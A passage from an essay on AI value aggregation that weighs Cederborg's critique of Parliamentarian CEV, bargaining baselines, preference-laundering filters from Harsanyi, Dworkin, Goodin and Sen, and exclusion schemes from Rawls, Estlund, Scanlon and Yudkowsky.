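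Some critics think Cederborg's thought experiment depends on unlimited utilities. They argue that if there is a limit to how bad anything can be for a person, a sufficiently terrible lesser punishment will be almost as bad as the maximum, and nobody would accept it to avoid a small risk of the maximum. Cederborg agreed that the heretics would refuse if the two punishments were that close. But he expects the maximum to be far worse, because a very clever AI would design it without limits, whereas the lesser punishment includes only horrors that a heretic can comprehend.

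A limit on utilities restricts how bad the lesser punishment can be. If 1% of people are fanatics and no outcome can have a utility below −100, the heretics will accept nothing below −0.01. But the limit doesn't fix the random-dictator baseline, since Yudkowsky's example works without any utility below −100.

Another objection is that true fanatics are rare, and that many of them, like Bob, might change their minds on reflection. If only one person in a million would still want to create Hell, and Hell is still worth −100 to everyone else, then everyone else would concede at most 0.01% of the future. This is about 100 times the fanatics' share of the population, but a small loss for everyone else. Fanatics this rare could demand everything only if Hell were about a million times as bad as Heaven is good.

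Cederborg replied that the parliament will give the largest bonus to those most determined to hurt others, whatever group of people the AI serves, so the problem doesn't depend on religion or on any particular kind of fanatic. He is right about who gets the bonus, but its size depends on how many such people there are and how much harm they could do. The experiments on spite provide little evidence about either, since participants could only take small sums of money from one another.

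Critics have also questioned whether Hell would be so much worse than Heaven is good. Evolution may have given humans and animals a greater capacity for suffering than for happiness, but people might one day redesign minds to make the two equal. If Hell were worth only −1, everyone else would concede at most 2% of the future to trolls who made up 1% of the population, and the trolls could demand everything only if they made up half the population. But the delegates would be bargaining for people who exist now, whose minds haven't been redesigned. A troll in charge could also create new minds with an enormous capacity for suffering, as the AI does in Cederborg's lesser punishment.

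Refusing to reward threats wouldn't solve the problem, for the same reason that forbidding them wouldn't protect ELYSIUM. The fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody else would know how they voted.

### Who gains from other baselines

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so the designer has to choose a baseline. They consider a random dictator, doing nothing, and giving each side its worst available outcome. With 1% trolls and the same utilities as before, the results depend heavily on the baseline. Under majority rule the 99% decide, and the other results in the table are calculated with Nash's rule.

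| What happens without an agreement | What the 99% expect | Trolls' share of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets its own worst outcome | −100 | Everything |
| A random person decides | −0.01 | 3% |
| Everyone gets 0 | 0 | 1% |
| A random person decides but may not harm anyone | 0.99 | 1% |
| The majority decides | 1 | Nothing |

The baseline of 0 for everyone could represent the status quo, but people's lives are now very unequal, and a status quo baseline favours those who are already doing well. Suppose Ana and Ben can share benefits worth 10 in total. If Ana would have 4 without an agreement and Ben, who is ill, would have 0, Nash's rule gives her 7 and him 3. This baseline can also reward existing cruelty. A tyrant who enjoys ruling his subjects would have to be compensated for freeing them, and the more he enjoyed ruling, the more he could ask for.

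Without the AI, states might fight or somebody else might build a different one, so using that world as the baseline favours whoever would do best in the contest. If the trolls had a 1% chance of getting control of a rival AI and using it to create Hell, while everyone else could otherwise expect Heaven, the calculation would be the same as Yudkowsky's. Unlike an imaginary lottery, which designers can decide not to use, this danger would remain whatever baseline they chose. Powerful states may also refuse any scheme that offers them less than they could take by force.

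Majority rule gives small groups of fanatics nothing, but Cederborg warns that it would let even the narrowest solid majority do anything it liked to everyone else. If 51% of people mildly enjoyed seeing the other 49% suffer, they could make them suffer without offering anything in return. Bostrom introduced the imaginary lottery to take away this absolute power, so simply removing the lottery would bring it back.

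The remaining option is to protect each person with boundaries that nobody may cross without their consent, whoever wins the draw. The first baseline in davidad's plan does something like this. Cederborg wants each person to have a say over other people's wishes about them, which would have a similar effect. Protected boundaries favour people whom others want to hurt, and they limit what people can get if their main wishes are about other people's lives.

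Boundaries that protect only a heretic's body and property still let the AI torment him by creating minds he cares about and making them suffer. But if the boundaries protect everything he cares about, he can veto much of what other people do with their own lives, and a fanatic who cares about how heretics live can do the same.

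## Discounting preferences because of their content

Boundaries limit what may happen to a person, whatever other people want. Designers could instead launder preferences, which means having an AI ignore, discount or alter some of them because of their content. For example, the AI would still consider a fanatic's preferences about his health, work and holidays, but it would give no weight to his preference that heretics suffer.

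To see what different filters would do, suppose that four people each want something that would cost Steve a great deal:

- Carl is a sadist. He wants to see Steve in pain because he would enjoy it.
- Mia wants to be richer than Steve.
- Helen wants her daughter to get the last place at a medical school, for which Steve has also applied.
- Omar, whom Steve once robbed and beat, wants him to go to prison.

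Most people would probably want the AI to ignore Carl and listen to Helen. They would disagree more about Mia and Omar.

### Why anyone would ignore a preference

If a decision-maker adds up everyone's satisfaction, Carl's enjoyment counts in favour of hurting Steve. One sadist's enjoyment is unlikely to outweigh his victim's suffering, but a crowd's might. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority lives among them. The sum of satisfactions could then favour removing the minority.

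The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are far-fetched, because nobody's hatred is that intense. But Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that mild hatred is enough if the crowd is large. Suppose that Steve would lose 10,000 units of utility from being hurt and each onlooker would gain 1. Hurting him then increases total utility if there are more than 10,000 onlookers. If each onlooker's gain counts for only a hundredth of its size, the threshold rises to a million. Only a weight of zero protects Steve however large the crowd is, so Chang would exclude such satisfactions entirely.

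A malicious person can still do damage in a strict consensus scheme by using the veto, even though nobody adds up utilities. In Randall's cake example, the fanatic would block an equal split because he hates the heretics having cake. If the AI ignores that hatred, it counts him as gaining two cakes like everybody else and treats the equal split as a Pareto improvement.

The real fanatic would still refuse it. Laundering his preferences replaces his consent with that of an imaginary fanatic who cares only about his own cake. Whether this is legitimate depends on the reason for ignoring his other preferences.

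### Goodwill and its limits

The economist Harsanyi gave the best-known reason for discounting preferences because of their content in an essay first published in 1977. He was a utilitarian who thought that what is good for a person depends only on that person's own preferences, but he wanted to filter those preferences twice. The first filter replaces a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in their behaviour, with their *true* preferences. These are what they would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for rational choice. The second removes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences.

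Harsanyi argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. My goodwill towards Carl may oblige me to help him in many ways, but it can't oblige me to help him hurt Steve out of malice. Carl remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", because his hostile preferences don't count.

On this argument, nobody else has a duty to help Carl hurt Steve, even if Carl would enjoy it and it would be good for him. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Carl's enjoyment is worthless when nobody suffers for it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists invariably do harm. If Carl would be content with a simulated victim who feels nothing, Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to refuse him one. An AI could ignore his wish for Steve to suffer and still try to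 give him the enjoyment some other way.

Harsanyi's filter would keep Helen's wish. In the 1977 essay he treated special concern for one's own family as an ordinary personal preference. (According to Chang, he later came to favour excluding all preferences about what other people get, kind ones included.)

Mia is harder to classify. Envy is on Harsanyi's list, but she may bear Steve no ill will and only want to be ahead of him. If "envy" covers her, it may also cover many of the people in the Harvard survey who preferred a lower income if it was higher than everyone else's.

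Harsanyi also lists resentment, which many victims of crime surely feel. Omar could reply that he wants justice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from *altruistic punishment*, which means punishing someone for violating social norms. By that distinction Omar may not be malicious, but Harsanyi still wouldn't count his wish, because he also excluded people's moral views from the utilities he added up. He would count only Omar's more personal reasons, such as wanting to be safe.

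### Dworkin's charge of double counting

Ronald Dworkin's filter removes all external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get. In his example, a law school excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances (a personal preference) or because he despises black people (an external one). Dworkin would count only the personal preference.

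Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose a place at medical school is worth 10 to Steve and 8 to Helen's daughter. If only their own wishes count, Steve gets it. But if Helen's wish for her daughter adds another 3, the daughter wins by 11 to 10, because Steve has no family to add to his total. He thought this fails to treat Steve as an equal, since Steve's chances depend on other people's affection or respect for him.

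The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that *ignoring* Helen's wish treats people unequally. She is a separate person with one set of wishes, and leaving out some of them undercounts her. Hart seems right about the counting. The daughter has more support than Steve because more people want her to succeed, and nobody's wish has been counted twice. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

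Dworkin's other argument is about the content of some external preferences. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they must think the Nazi's view is false. Dworkin concluded that they can't treat the Nazi's preference as one more taste to satisfy.

Chang replies that there is no strict contradiction. A utilitarian can believe that a political theory is false, argue against it, and still count the satisfaction its believers would get from seeing it put into practice. The argument also excludes too much, because it applies to every political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones that few people find offensive.

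If utilitarian officials have to give weight to everyone's views about justice, their own conclusions about justice will depend partly on how popular each view is. The political theorist Brian Barry thought it would be rather eccentric for a utilitarian to factor Barry's judgment into the utilitarian's own judgment about social welfare. People who state a moral view usually want others to consider whether it is true, and they may be insulted if it is weighed like a taste for strawberries.

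### Losing kindness along with malice

Dworkin's filter removes Helen's wish as well as Carl's and Omar's. Dworkin accepted that it excludes kind preferences, and this is sometimes an advantage. Chang describes a white man who enjoys seeing black people succeed but enjoys the success of other white people more. He wishes nobody harm, but if millions of people feel as he does, the sum of their kind wishes will favour white people whenever something is scarce.

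The loss of benevolence is more serious when those who need it are not represented themselves. In a scheme that gives delegates only to living humans, animals count only because some people care about them. That concern is an external preference, so if the AI ignores such preferences, the animal-rights activists in Arbital's example lose their influence and nobody else represents the animals.

Dworkin went further and excluded some wishes that people have about their own lives. An ascetic may want less of something so that others can have more, and Dworkin treated this wish as external because it comes from a political or moral belief. Chang points out that if an environmentalist recycles out of conviction, a planner who gives the conviction no weight will see wasted effort and try to make her recycle less. Chang would therefore count people's moral views about how to run their own lives,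 but not their views about how other people should live.

Dworkin's definition also has a gap. An external preference is about who gets which goods, but Dworkin didn't specify what a good is. Carl could claim that he wants a good for himself, the enjoyment of watching Steve suffer. As Chang notes, any external preference becomes a personal one if satisfying it counts as a good. To exclude Carl's preference, the AI has to look at what he enjoys, and Dworkin's distinction doesn't determine how closely it should look.

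### Reasons the person could accept

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin tried to justify laundering by appealing to people's own preferences. He distinguished output filters, which forbid certain results as constitutional rights do, from input filters, which stop certain wishes from counting. Goodin preferred input filters because a decision-maker can insult people just by weighing a degrading wish about them. A right might protect Steve from torture, but the AI would still have counted Carl's pleasure as a benefit.

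Some of Goodin's reasons are fairly easy to accept. A person may choose badly because they lack information, so their choice doesn't show what they want. They may also have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes. If Carl is ashamed of his cruelty and wishes he were rid of it, an AI serves him by ignoring it.

Another of his arguments is ingenious but not very convincing. He suggests that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. The sadist's enjoyment therefore depends on public respect for human dignity, so the decision-maker should maintain that respect even though the sadist demands the opposite. But Carl may enjoy Steve's pain for its own sake, and even if he does want Steve to have dignity, he might want it only so that he can take it away.

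Goodin's most useful suggestion for a consensus scheme is *reciprocal forbearance*, in which each person gives up their meddlesome wishes on condition that everyone else does the same. Unlike the other filters, this one could be adopted by agreement. But people will judge that agreement by their current preferences. If Mia and Steve hated each other as much as Ana and Ben did at their worst, they would refuse to end their feud even though both their lives would improve. Reciprocal forbearance is therefore hardest to agree on when ill will is strong enough to cause a deadlock.

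It also requires that people need something from one another. Goodin recognised that a secure majority may never need a small minority's restraint. He thought that if the majority protects the minority anyway, it must do so out of moral conviction. Carl would likewise have little reason to join if nobody wanted to hurt him.

### The prude and the lewd

Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that meddlesome preferences cause trouble even when nobody is cruel. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom Econlib calls Mr Prude and Mr Lewd. Mr Prude would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Mr Lewd. Mr Lewd would like to read it, but he would get more pleasure from knowing that Mr Prude had to.

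| Outcome | Mr Prude's ranking | Mr Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | First | Third |
| Mr Prude reads it | Second | First |
| Mr Lewd reads it | Third | Second |

Suppose that each man has the final say over his own reading, and that society prefers anything they both prefer. Then:

1. If the choice is between Mr Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Mr Lewd's. He prefers to read it, so this is better than nobody reading it.
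2. If the choice is between Mr Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Mr Prude's. He prefers not to, so nobody reading it is better than Mr Prude reading it.
3. Both men prefer Mr Prude reading it to Mr Lewd reading it, so unanimity makes the first of these better.

These judgments form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another is better under one of the three rules. The liberty involved is minimal, since each man controls only one small choice about his own life. Sen concluded that no rule can both guarantee even this much liberty and follow unanimous preferences, whatever people want.

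Filtering out the external preferences breaks the circle. If the AI counts only what each man wants for his own reading, Mr Lewd gets the book and Mr Prude doesn't have to read it. But both men would prefer that Mr Prude read it instead. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell claim that any standard of social welfare that depends on something besides people's utilities will sometimes do the same, choosing an outcome that everybody likes less than another. They would therefore count all preferences, including objectionable ones.

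The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a simpler remedy, letting people trade their rights. Mr Prude can promise to read the book if Mr Lewd promises not to. Sen replied with a practical objection, that nobody could check whether Mr Prude had really read it. He also said the two might refuse the deal because they believe in minding their own business. Chang answers that if one of them refuses on principle, he doesn't prefer the swap once everything he cares about counts, so there is no unanimous preference for society to overrule.

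Gibbard's answer seems right when two people actually make the deal. It doesn't cover an AI that inspects their preferences, finds that both would like the swap, and gives Mr Prude the book without asking, because neither man would have waived a right. Robert Nozick's view would rule this out, since he held that people's rights fix some features of the world before any collective choice begins.

Chang applies unanimity first and a filter second. If everybody prefers one outcome to another, all things considered, society prefers it too, however meddlesome their reasons. Society ignores external preferences only when people disagree. Mr Prude and Mr Lewd may therefore have their swap, but Carl's wish is ignored because Steve objects. Chang admits that such rules break some conditions that theorists usually impose on a measure of social welfare, though he thinks those conditions are too strict.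 Among billions of people, however, unanimity will be rare, so the filter would apply to nearly every choice.

List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, finds that a version of Sen's paradox also applies to Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) traces the arguments over the paradox from 1971 to 1996, when Sen was still answering critics.

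### Filters for AI

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell takes up Harsanyi's argument and suggests that AI designers could make an exception for sadism, so that a machine built to serve everyone's preferences would ignore a wish to hurt someone. Envy and pride are more awkward for him because they are much more common than sadism and have the same mathematical effect, making one person more satisfied when another is worse off.

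In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes changing Parliamentarian CEV so that the AI ignores some of the preferences people have about each other. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it is concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule would protect everybody else. The fanatics' delegates could no longer use the maximum punishment to extract concessions, because the AI would ignore the wish behind it.

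Cederborg derives the rule from a broader objection to any AI that does what a group wants. If the group has billions of members, Steve has no meaningful influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, even though he has the most to lose. The rule gives him that influence without giving him any special status. Cederborg presents the rule as the starting point for a large family of designs and doesn't claim that it would make an AI safe.

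The rule excludes Carl's sadistic wish unless Steve approves of it. If Steve enjoys pain and wants Carl's company, the wish counts, which seems better than excluding all sadistic preferences. Unlike Dworkin's filter, the rule also counts benevolent preferences, so Helen's wish counts because it expresses concern for her daughter.

Omar fares worse under this rule because Steve is unlikely to approve of anybody's wish to see him in prison. Each offender can therefore block wishes for his own punishment. The AI might still lock Steve up because other people want to be safe, but it would give no weight to Omar's belief that Steve deserves prison. Opponents of retribution would welcome this, while Omar would say the rule favors the robber.

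Both conditions in the rule are open to interpretation. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading is good enough, but an inquisitor who wants to burn Steve to save his soul sincerely believes he is concerned for Steve's well-being. To exclude the inquisitor's preference, the AI has to judge what is good for Steve. If it leaves that judgment to Steve, a friend's wish that Steve would stop drinking won't count either, unless Steve approves of it.

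Steve's approval may also be worth little if he has no good alternative. The title of Barry's essay on objectionable preferences alludes to a novel by Graham Greene, in which the rich Doctor Fischer gives his guests expensive presents if they let him humiliate them. The guests accept out of greed. If Steve accepted such an offer because he was starving, the AI would learn more from his approval about his hunger than about the humiliation.

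### Whether "richer than Steve" is about Steve

Cederborg's rule can't be applied to Mia until someone decides what her wish is about. Although she could say that it concerns only her own position, she might get what she wants if Steve lost half his money and hers stayed the same. An AI that counted her wish would have a reason to make Steve poorer, which the rule should prevent.

One possible test is whether a change in Steve's life alone could satisfy the wish. This test would catch Mia's wish, but it would also catch the wish of a neighbour who wants quiet on the street where Steve plays the trumpet. Steve could then block the neighbour's wish for sleep. Another test is whether the wish mentions Steve. This is too easy to pass, because a wish to see all heretics punished doesn't mention Steve, and neither does a wish to be the richest person in town.

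A better test, though harder to apply, is to separate ends from means by asking whether the person would still want the change in Steve's life if they already had what it was supposed to bring. The neighbour would be happy with soundproof walls, but Mia would be happy with more money only if it put her ahead of Steve, so her wish is partly about him.

Even if the AI knows that Mia's wish is partly about Steve, it has to decide what remains when that part is gone. Suppose her utility is her wealth minus half of Steve's, plus the value she puts on her free time. As with Ana's resentment of Ben, there are two equivalent ways to write the part about wealth:

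- Mia's wealth − 0.5 × Steve's wealth
- 0.5 × Mia's wealth + 0.5 × (Mia's wealth − Steve's wealth)

In the first version, the AI can delete the term for Steve's wealth, which leaves Mia's wealth at full value. In the second, it can delete the term for the gap between their wealth, which leaves hers at half value. Suppose a job would add 10 to Mia's wealth but take up free time worth 7 to her. The AI would count the job as a gain of 3 for her after the first deletion and a loss of 2 after the second.

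The real Mia would take the job, so the second filter overrides her decision about her own work, although the point was only to protect Steve. This isn't absurd, because if half of money's value to Mia comes from being ahead, an AI that gives no weight to being ahead should also think that money matters less to her. Her choices can't show which filter is right, because both formulas predict the same choices.

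### Why people want what they want

All of these filters require information that a ranking of outcomes doesn't contain. Chang repeats Sen's comparison of two societies. In one, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, and the poor man enjoys it. If the gains and losses in utility are the same, a theory based only on utilities can't rank one society above the other. Goodin thought the remedy was to collect more information about people's reasons, their other wants and how all these wants fit together.

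*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, applies this idea to AI. It argues that preferences fail to capture the meaning of people's values, and that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. If those norms forbade assistants to help one person hurt another, an assistant that followed them would turn Carl away without first measuring how much he would enjoy the result. Because norms would vary by role, Omar's demand might be out of place in a conversation with an assistant but proper in court testimony.

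This is an advantage over filters that treat a wish the same in every context. It also explains why people who would ignore Carl might hesitate to ignore Omar, since courts exist partly to hear demands like his. But someone still has to choose the norms, and if everyone affected must agree to them, Carl and the fanatics get a say in writing them.

### Hoping that reflection removes malice

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also filters wishes, dropping any that wouldn't survive reflection. It may appeal to designers because it spares them from listing bad wishes.

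Harsanyi gives a reason to doubt that better information and careful thought would be enough to remove malicious preferences. He defines a person's "true" preferences as the ones they would have under those conditions, and he excludes malice separately because true preferences might include it.

Reflection has a fair chance of removing wishes based on mistakes, such as those of players who destroyed money because they wrongly expected their partner to do the same. Omar might give up his demand if he learned that the police had arrested the wrong man. But knowledge can also create grudges. Omar might want a longer sentence if he learned that Steve had boasted about the robbery, and a woman who had always got on with her brother might resent him if she discovered that he had cheated her.

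Carl knows that Steve would be in pain, and the pain is what he enjoys, so he isn't making that kind of mistake. A more vivid understanding of what Steve feels might move Carl to pity, or it might increase his pleasure. Careful reasoning won't necessarily change his preference either, because enjoying other people's pain while avoiding one's own isn't inconsistent.

CEV relies on more than information. Bringing Carl closer to the person he wishes he were would help if he is ashamed of his cruelty, but it might make him worse if he is proud of being hard and regrets his occasional softness. Growing up further together, another of Yudkowsky's conditions, may produce sympathy, but it can also produce hostility, as it has in many family feuds.

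Designers could build kindness into the process, for instance by letting Carl reflect only in a calm and sympathetic mood. Harsanyi's definition leaves some room for this, since somebody has to decide which state of mind is most suitable for rational choice. But if designers choose the mood because it removes malice, or keep the reflection going until the malice has gone, they have in effect drawn up a list of bad wishes after all. If they don't steer the process, they are guessing that reflection will remove malice, and there is little evidence for or against that.

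### Who draws the line

The filters treat the four people quite differently.

| Filter | Carl, the sadist | Mia, the status-seeker | Helen, the parent | Omar, the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's goodwill test (1977) | Ignored | Ignored if she is envious | Counted | Ignored, apart from his own safety |
| Dworkin's ban on external preferences | Ignored, unless his enjoyment counts as a good | Unclear | Ignored | Ignored, apart from his own safety |
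| Cederborg's consent rule | Ignored unless Steve approves | Ignored if her wish is about Steve | Counted | Ignored unless Steve approves |
| Reflection | May survive | May turn into a wish for respect | Probably survives | Depends on what Steve did |

Each of these filters involves a moral view that some people reject. Someone who thinks justice requires punishment will regard Omar's wish as the most serious of the four. He will think an AI has its priorities backwards if it listens to Helen's ambitions for her daughter and ignores Omar. Bob, who thinks an AI must punish heretics, would see laundering as one more reason to call the AI unethical.

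Counting every preference also takes a side, because it makes Steve's safety depend on how many people would enjoy seeing him hurt. Steve has as much reason to reject that as Bob has to reject laundering. Since designers can't avoid taking a side, they could start with the narrowest filter, which would ignore a person's wish for someone else to suffer only if that person has suffered no wrong and appeals to no principle. Few moral views would oblige anyone to help Carl. The filter loses supporters as it widens to cover retribution, rank and family loyalty.

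Nobody has found a clear boundary between preferences that should count and those that should be discounted. Harsanyi said that a theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward for utilitarians, but left it for another occasion. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested excluding only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. But Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, noted that someone can believe certain roles are immoral for women without believing that women are worth less than men. Baker's rule might then count that person's wish to keep women out of those roles.

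A filter also gives people a reason to hide their motives. Goodin proposed barring racist arguments from legislative debates, but admitted that legislators could still pass racist laws for other stated reasons. An AI that could read minds would detect the hidden motives, but some cases would still be difficult. A homeowner with no prejudice may want to keep members of a minority off his street because prejudiced buyers would then pay less for his house. His preference is personal, but it does the same harm as the buyers' preferences.

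People could try to settle the boundary by agreement, but they would need to know whose wishes count while they negotiate. If the filter applies only after everyone has accepted it, either Carl or Omar can veto it. If it applies from the start, someone else has already decided that Omar's demand for justice won't influence the rules about justice.

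## Leaving people out of the agreement

Designers who expect Carl to veto their filter could leave Carl himself out instead. *Exclusion* means that a scheme no longer requires the acceptance of a particular person, or of some part of a person's decision-making.

Excluding Carl from the agreement takes away his say in everything, whereas an AI that launders his preferences ignores only his wish to see Steve in pain. Suppose Carl has kidney disease, and his town can have either a clinic or a stadium. If the AI launders his preferences, it still needs his agreement, so he can hold out for the clinic. If it excludes him, he gets treatment only if other people want a clinic or care what happens to him.

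Unanimous support among the remaining people may not mean much, because the backers of any proposal can get it by dropping everyone who votes against them. The agreement carries more weight if they chose the group beforehand, by a standard that doesn't depend on the proposal. Political philosophers have a similar difficulty when they ask which principles everybody could accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the answer has to lie somewhere between what people already consent to and what is true, because otherwise the idea of acceptability would add nothing to the ideas of consent and truth.

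### Agreement among reasonable citizens

The philosopher John Rawls wanted the basic rules of a democracy to rest on reasons that all *reasonable* citizens could accept. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) defines reasonable people as those who see one another as free and equal, offer others fair terms of cooperation, and keep to those terms even against their own interests, provided that others do the same. They also accept the *burdens of judgment*, which are the causes of disagreement between reasonable people. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005) includes the difficulty of weighing different kinds of evidence and different values among these burdens. Someone who accepts them won't use the law to suppress a reasonable religion just because he thinks it is false.

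Fair terms must be ones that others could reasonably accept as equals, without being dominated or manipulated. Rawls's example is the theologian Michael Servetus, whom Calvin wanted to burn at the stake. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but nobody could expect him to accept them.

Rawls didn't expect even reasonable citizens to agree about every law. They vote, and the losers treat the result as binding because they think the winners' reasons were at least reasonable. So the agreement he looked for is mostly about which reasons may justify the use of power, and it gives nobody a veto over particular outcomes.

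His test concerns the terms people offer one another, not their private desires, so its results differ from those of the filters. Mia can want to be richer than Steve and still be reasonable if she accepts fair rules under which he might overtake her. Omar is reasonable if he leaves Steve's sentence to a fair court. Even Carl might pass if he kept to fair terms and never acted on his cruelty. Bob fails because he rejects any terms that leave heretics in peace. Intef and Ahmose, who want the same stones for different temples, also fail if each refuses every arrangement that doesn't follow his own religion. Leaving them both out would end their deadlock, whereas ignoring malicious wishes would not.

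Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies, and he counted fundamentalism, the divine right of kings and dictatorship as unreasonable doctrines. An AI that affected the whole world would affect many people who sincerely believe in such doctrines, so his test could exclude many of them.

Jonathan Quong, a philosopher who defends a version of Rawls's view, accepts this limit. He tells Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that he is asking which laws and arguments are legitimate among people who already accept liberalism's basic ideas, not trying to justify liberalism to people who reject them. He adds that theories with a wider ambition also end up idealising people, since nobody wants repugnant views to determine basic principles. That seems right, but a scheme built on his view couldn't claim to be neutral between everyone's values.

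### Who chooses the group

In *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, Estlund (1998) asks what gives authority to the group whose acceptance is required. Suppose that people may use a principle to justify political power only if every member of a certain group can accept it, and that nobody else's acceptance matters. This rule is itself a principle about political power, so the group's members must be able to accept it too. They must therefore agree that all of them, and only they, have the right to reject principles. Estlund calls such a group *insular*.

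Redheads are not an insular group, because many redheads would think it absurd to give redheads this right. Reasonable citizens may well be an insular group, but perhaps the Branch Davidians were too. They were a religious sect, many of whose members died in a 1993 battle with the authorities in Waco, Texas. If each Branch Davidian thought that only Branch Davidians should have the right, they would pass the same test as reasonable citizens. We can't give the right to both groups, because each denies that the other has it.

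Estlund's solution is to claim that the rule about reasonable citizens is *true*, not only that reasonable citizens accept it. He would keep all other claims to truth out of political justification. Siscoe and Schaefer argue that his criticism of Rawls fails because political liberalism can remain non-committal.

Whoever is right about the theory, the designers of an AI have to choose a group whose agreement counts. Estlund's solution doesn't tell them which group to choose. He admits that a Branch Davidian can also claim that his own rule is the true one. Estlund replies that at most one such claim is true, but that gives an engineer no way to find out which.

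Proposals for CEV usually include everyone now alive. Arbital's page defends this as a simple boundary that takes in everyone in current politics. Dead people and animals have no vote, but the AI can include them later if the living would want that on reflection. The page concedes that this argument, taken alone, would equally support consulting only the people who built the AI. One reason it gives for including other living people is that they can get angry and withdraw their support. Babies and uncontacted tribes can't do either, and are included mostly because ignoring powerless people would be unkind. A reader commenting on the page lists several alternatives to equal votes for the living, such as weighting people by their current influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any choice is obvious.

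Leaving people out is a particular problem when a group is chosen for its kindness. If an AI consulted only people who care about others, many of them might object to its excluding everyone else.

### Losing a vote and losing protection

People can have no say in an agreement and still be protected by it. Quong doesn't think a society has to justify its basic rules to unreasonable people, but he insists that they remain members with the same entitlements as everybody else. Rawls likewise rejected separate standards of toleration for reasonable and unreasonable doctrines, holding that the same principles of justice set the limits on both.

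Quong denies that anyone has a protected right to *act* unreasonably. In his view, neo-Nazis have no such right to march claiming that other citizens lack equal standing, just as nobody has a right to steal on the grounds that the owner's interests don't matter. He still doesn't conclude that the police should stop the march, since governments that target a minority's speech may abuse that power.

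In *Unreasonableness and Rights*, Steiner objects to prohibiting conduct on the ground that it is unreasonable. He thinks the law should forbid it because it violates people's just rights, which have to be worked out independently. This would give an unpopular minority more security, because a government that wanted to restrict them would have to show whose rights they had violated and couldn't just call them unreasonable.

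Having a say doesn't guarantee protection either. In Parliamentarian CEV, the AI may torment heretics even though every heretic has a delegate who bargains perfectly for him.

| | Has a say | Has no say |
|---|---|---|
| Has protection | A citizen with full rights | A young child, or an unreasonable citizen in Quong's account |
| Has no protection | A heretic in Parliamentarian CEV | An animal that nobody cares about |

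An AI could protect the people it excluded from the agreement by never leaving them hungrier, sicker or in more danger than they would have been without the AI. Somebody else would have to decide what the protection covers, because letting excluded people judge for themselves whether they were worse off would give them back their veto.

T. M. Scanlon's test, from a 1982 essay, includes everyone in the agreement but counts only their reasonable objections. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Dave can object to rules that allow his punishment because they would ruin his life. Bob can object to rules that forbid it because they offend his sense of justice. If Dave's burden is much heavier than Bob's, Dave can reasonably reject the rules that allow the punishment, and it is unreasonable for Bob to reject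 the rules that forbid it. Bob's objection fails in this case, but he can still object if the AI proposes to lock him up for his beliefs.

Rawls's test may be closer to this than it looks. Estlund points out that nobody is reasonable all the time, so "reasonable people" has to mean either people when they are being reasonable or imaginary people who always are. Even a fanatic sometimes makes a reasonable objection, and on this reading a scheme should take it into account.

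Scanlon's approach has an advantage for an AI because it leaves nobody at the mercy of the rest. But it also requires the AI to weigh Dave's burden against Bob's, which Nash's utilities don't allow, and Bob would dispute the result. Estlund thinks contractualism, the family of moral theories that includes Scanlon's, may also face the problem of insular groups, since someone has to decide what makes a rejection reasonable.

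### When most people are selfish

Yudkowsky considered exclusion in a case where the majority is the problem. In an example on Arbital, Fred pays Grace to build an AI that follows CEV, and Evelyn decides not to oppose them. They then worry that 90% of people might be "selfish bastards" who, even after reflection, would want a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them.

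If so, Yudkowsky argues, Evelyn, Fred and Grace lose every reason they had for sharing control. Being fair to the 90% would be unfair to the artificial people. Excluding the 90% wouldn't betray any allies, since they neither supported the project nor permitted it. Evelyn, Fred and Grace can't defer to the majority as wiser, because they would still reject its verdict after reflecting on it themselves. And they can't count on bargaining to protect the artificial people, because the 90% would enjoy being masters so much that it would outweigh even a minority's strong opposition.

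The three could look at the AI's plans and overrule any they disliked, but then they would be tempted to overrule plans that merely didn't suit them. Yudkowsky suggests the following procedure instead:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive. If anyone would worry that somebody might check the result, the AI deletes that worry, so that people don't shape their wishes to pass the check.
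2. The AI separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. This second extrapolation votes yes or no on the first and can't amend it.
3. If the vote is yes, the AI carries out what everyone wants.
4. If it is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but drops the parts of their decision-making that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power.
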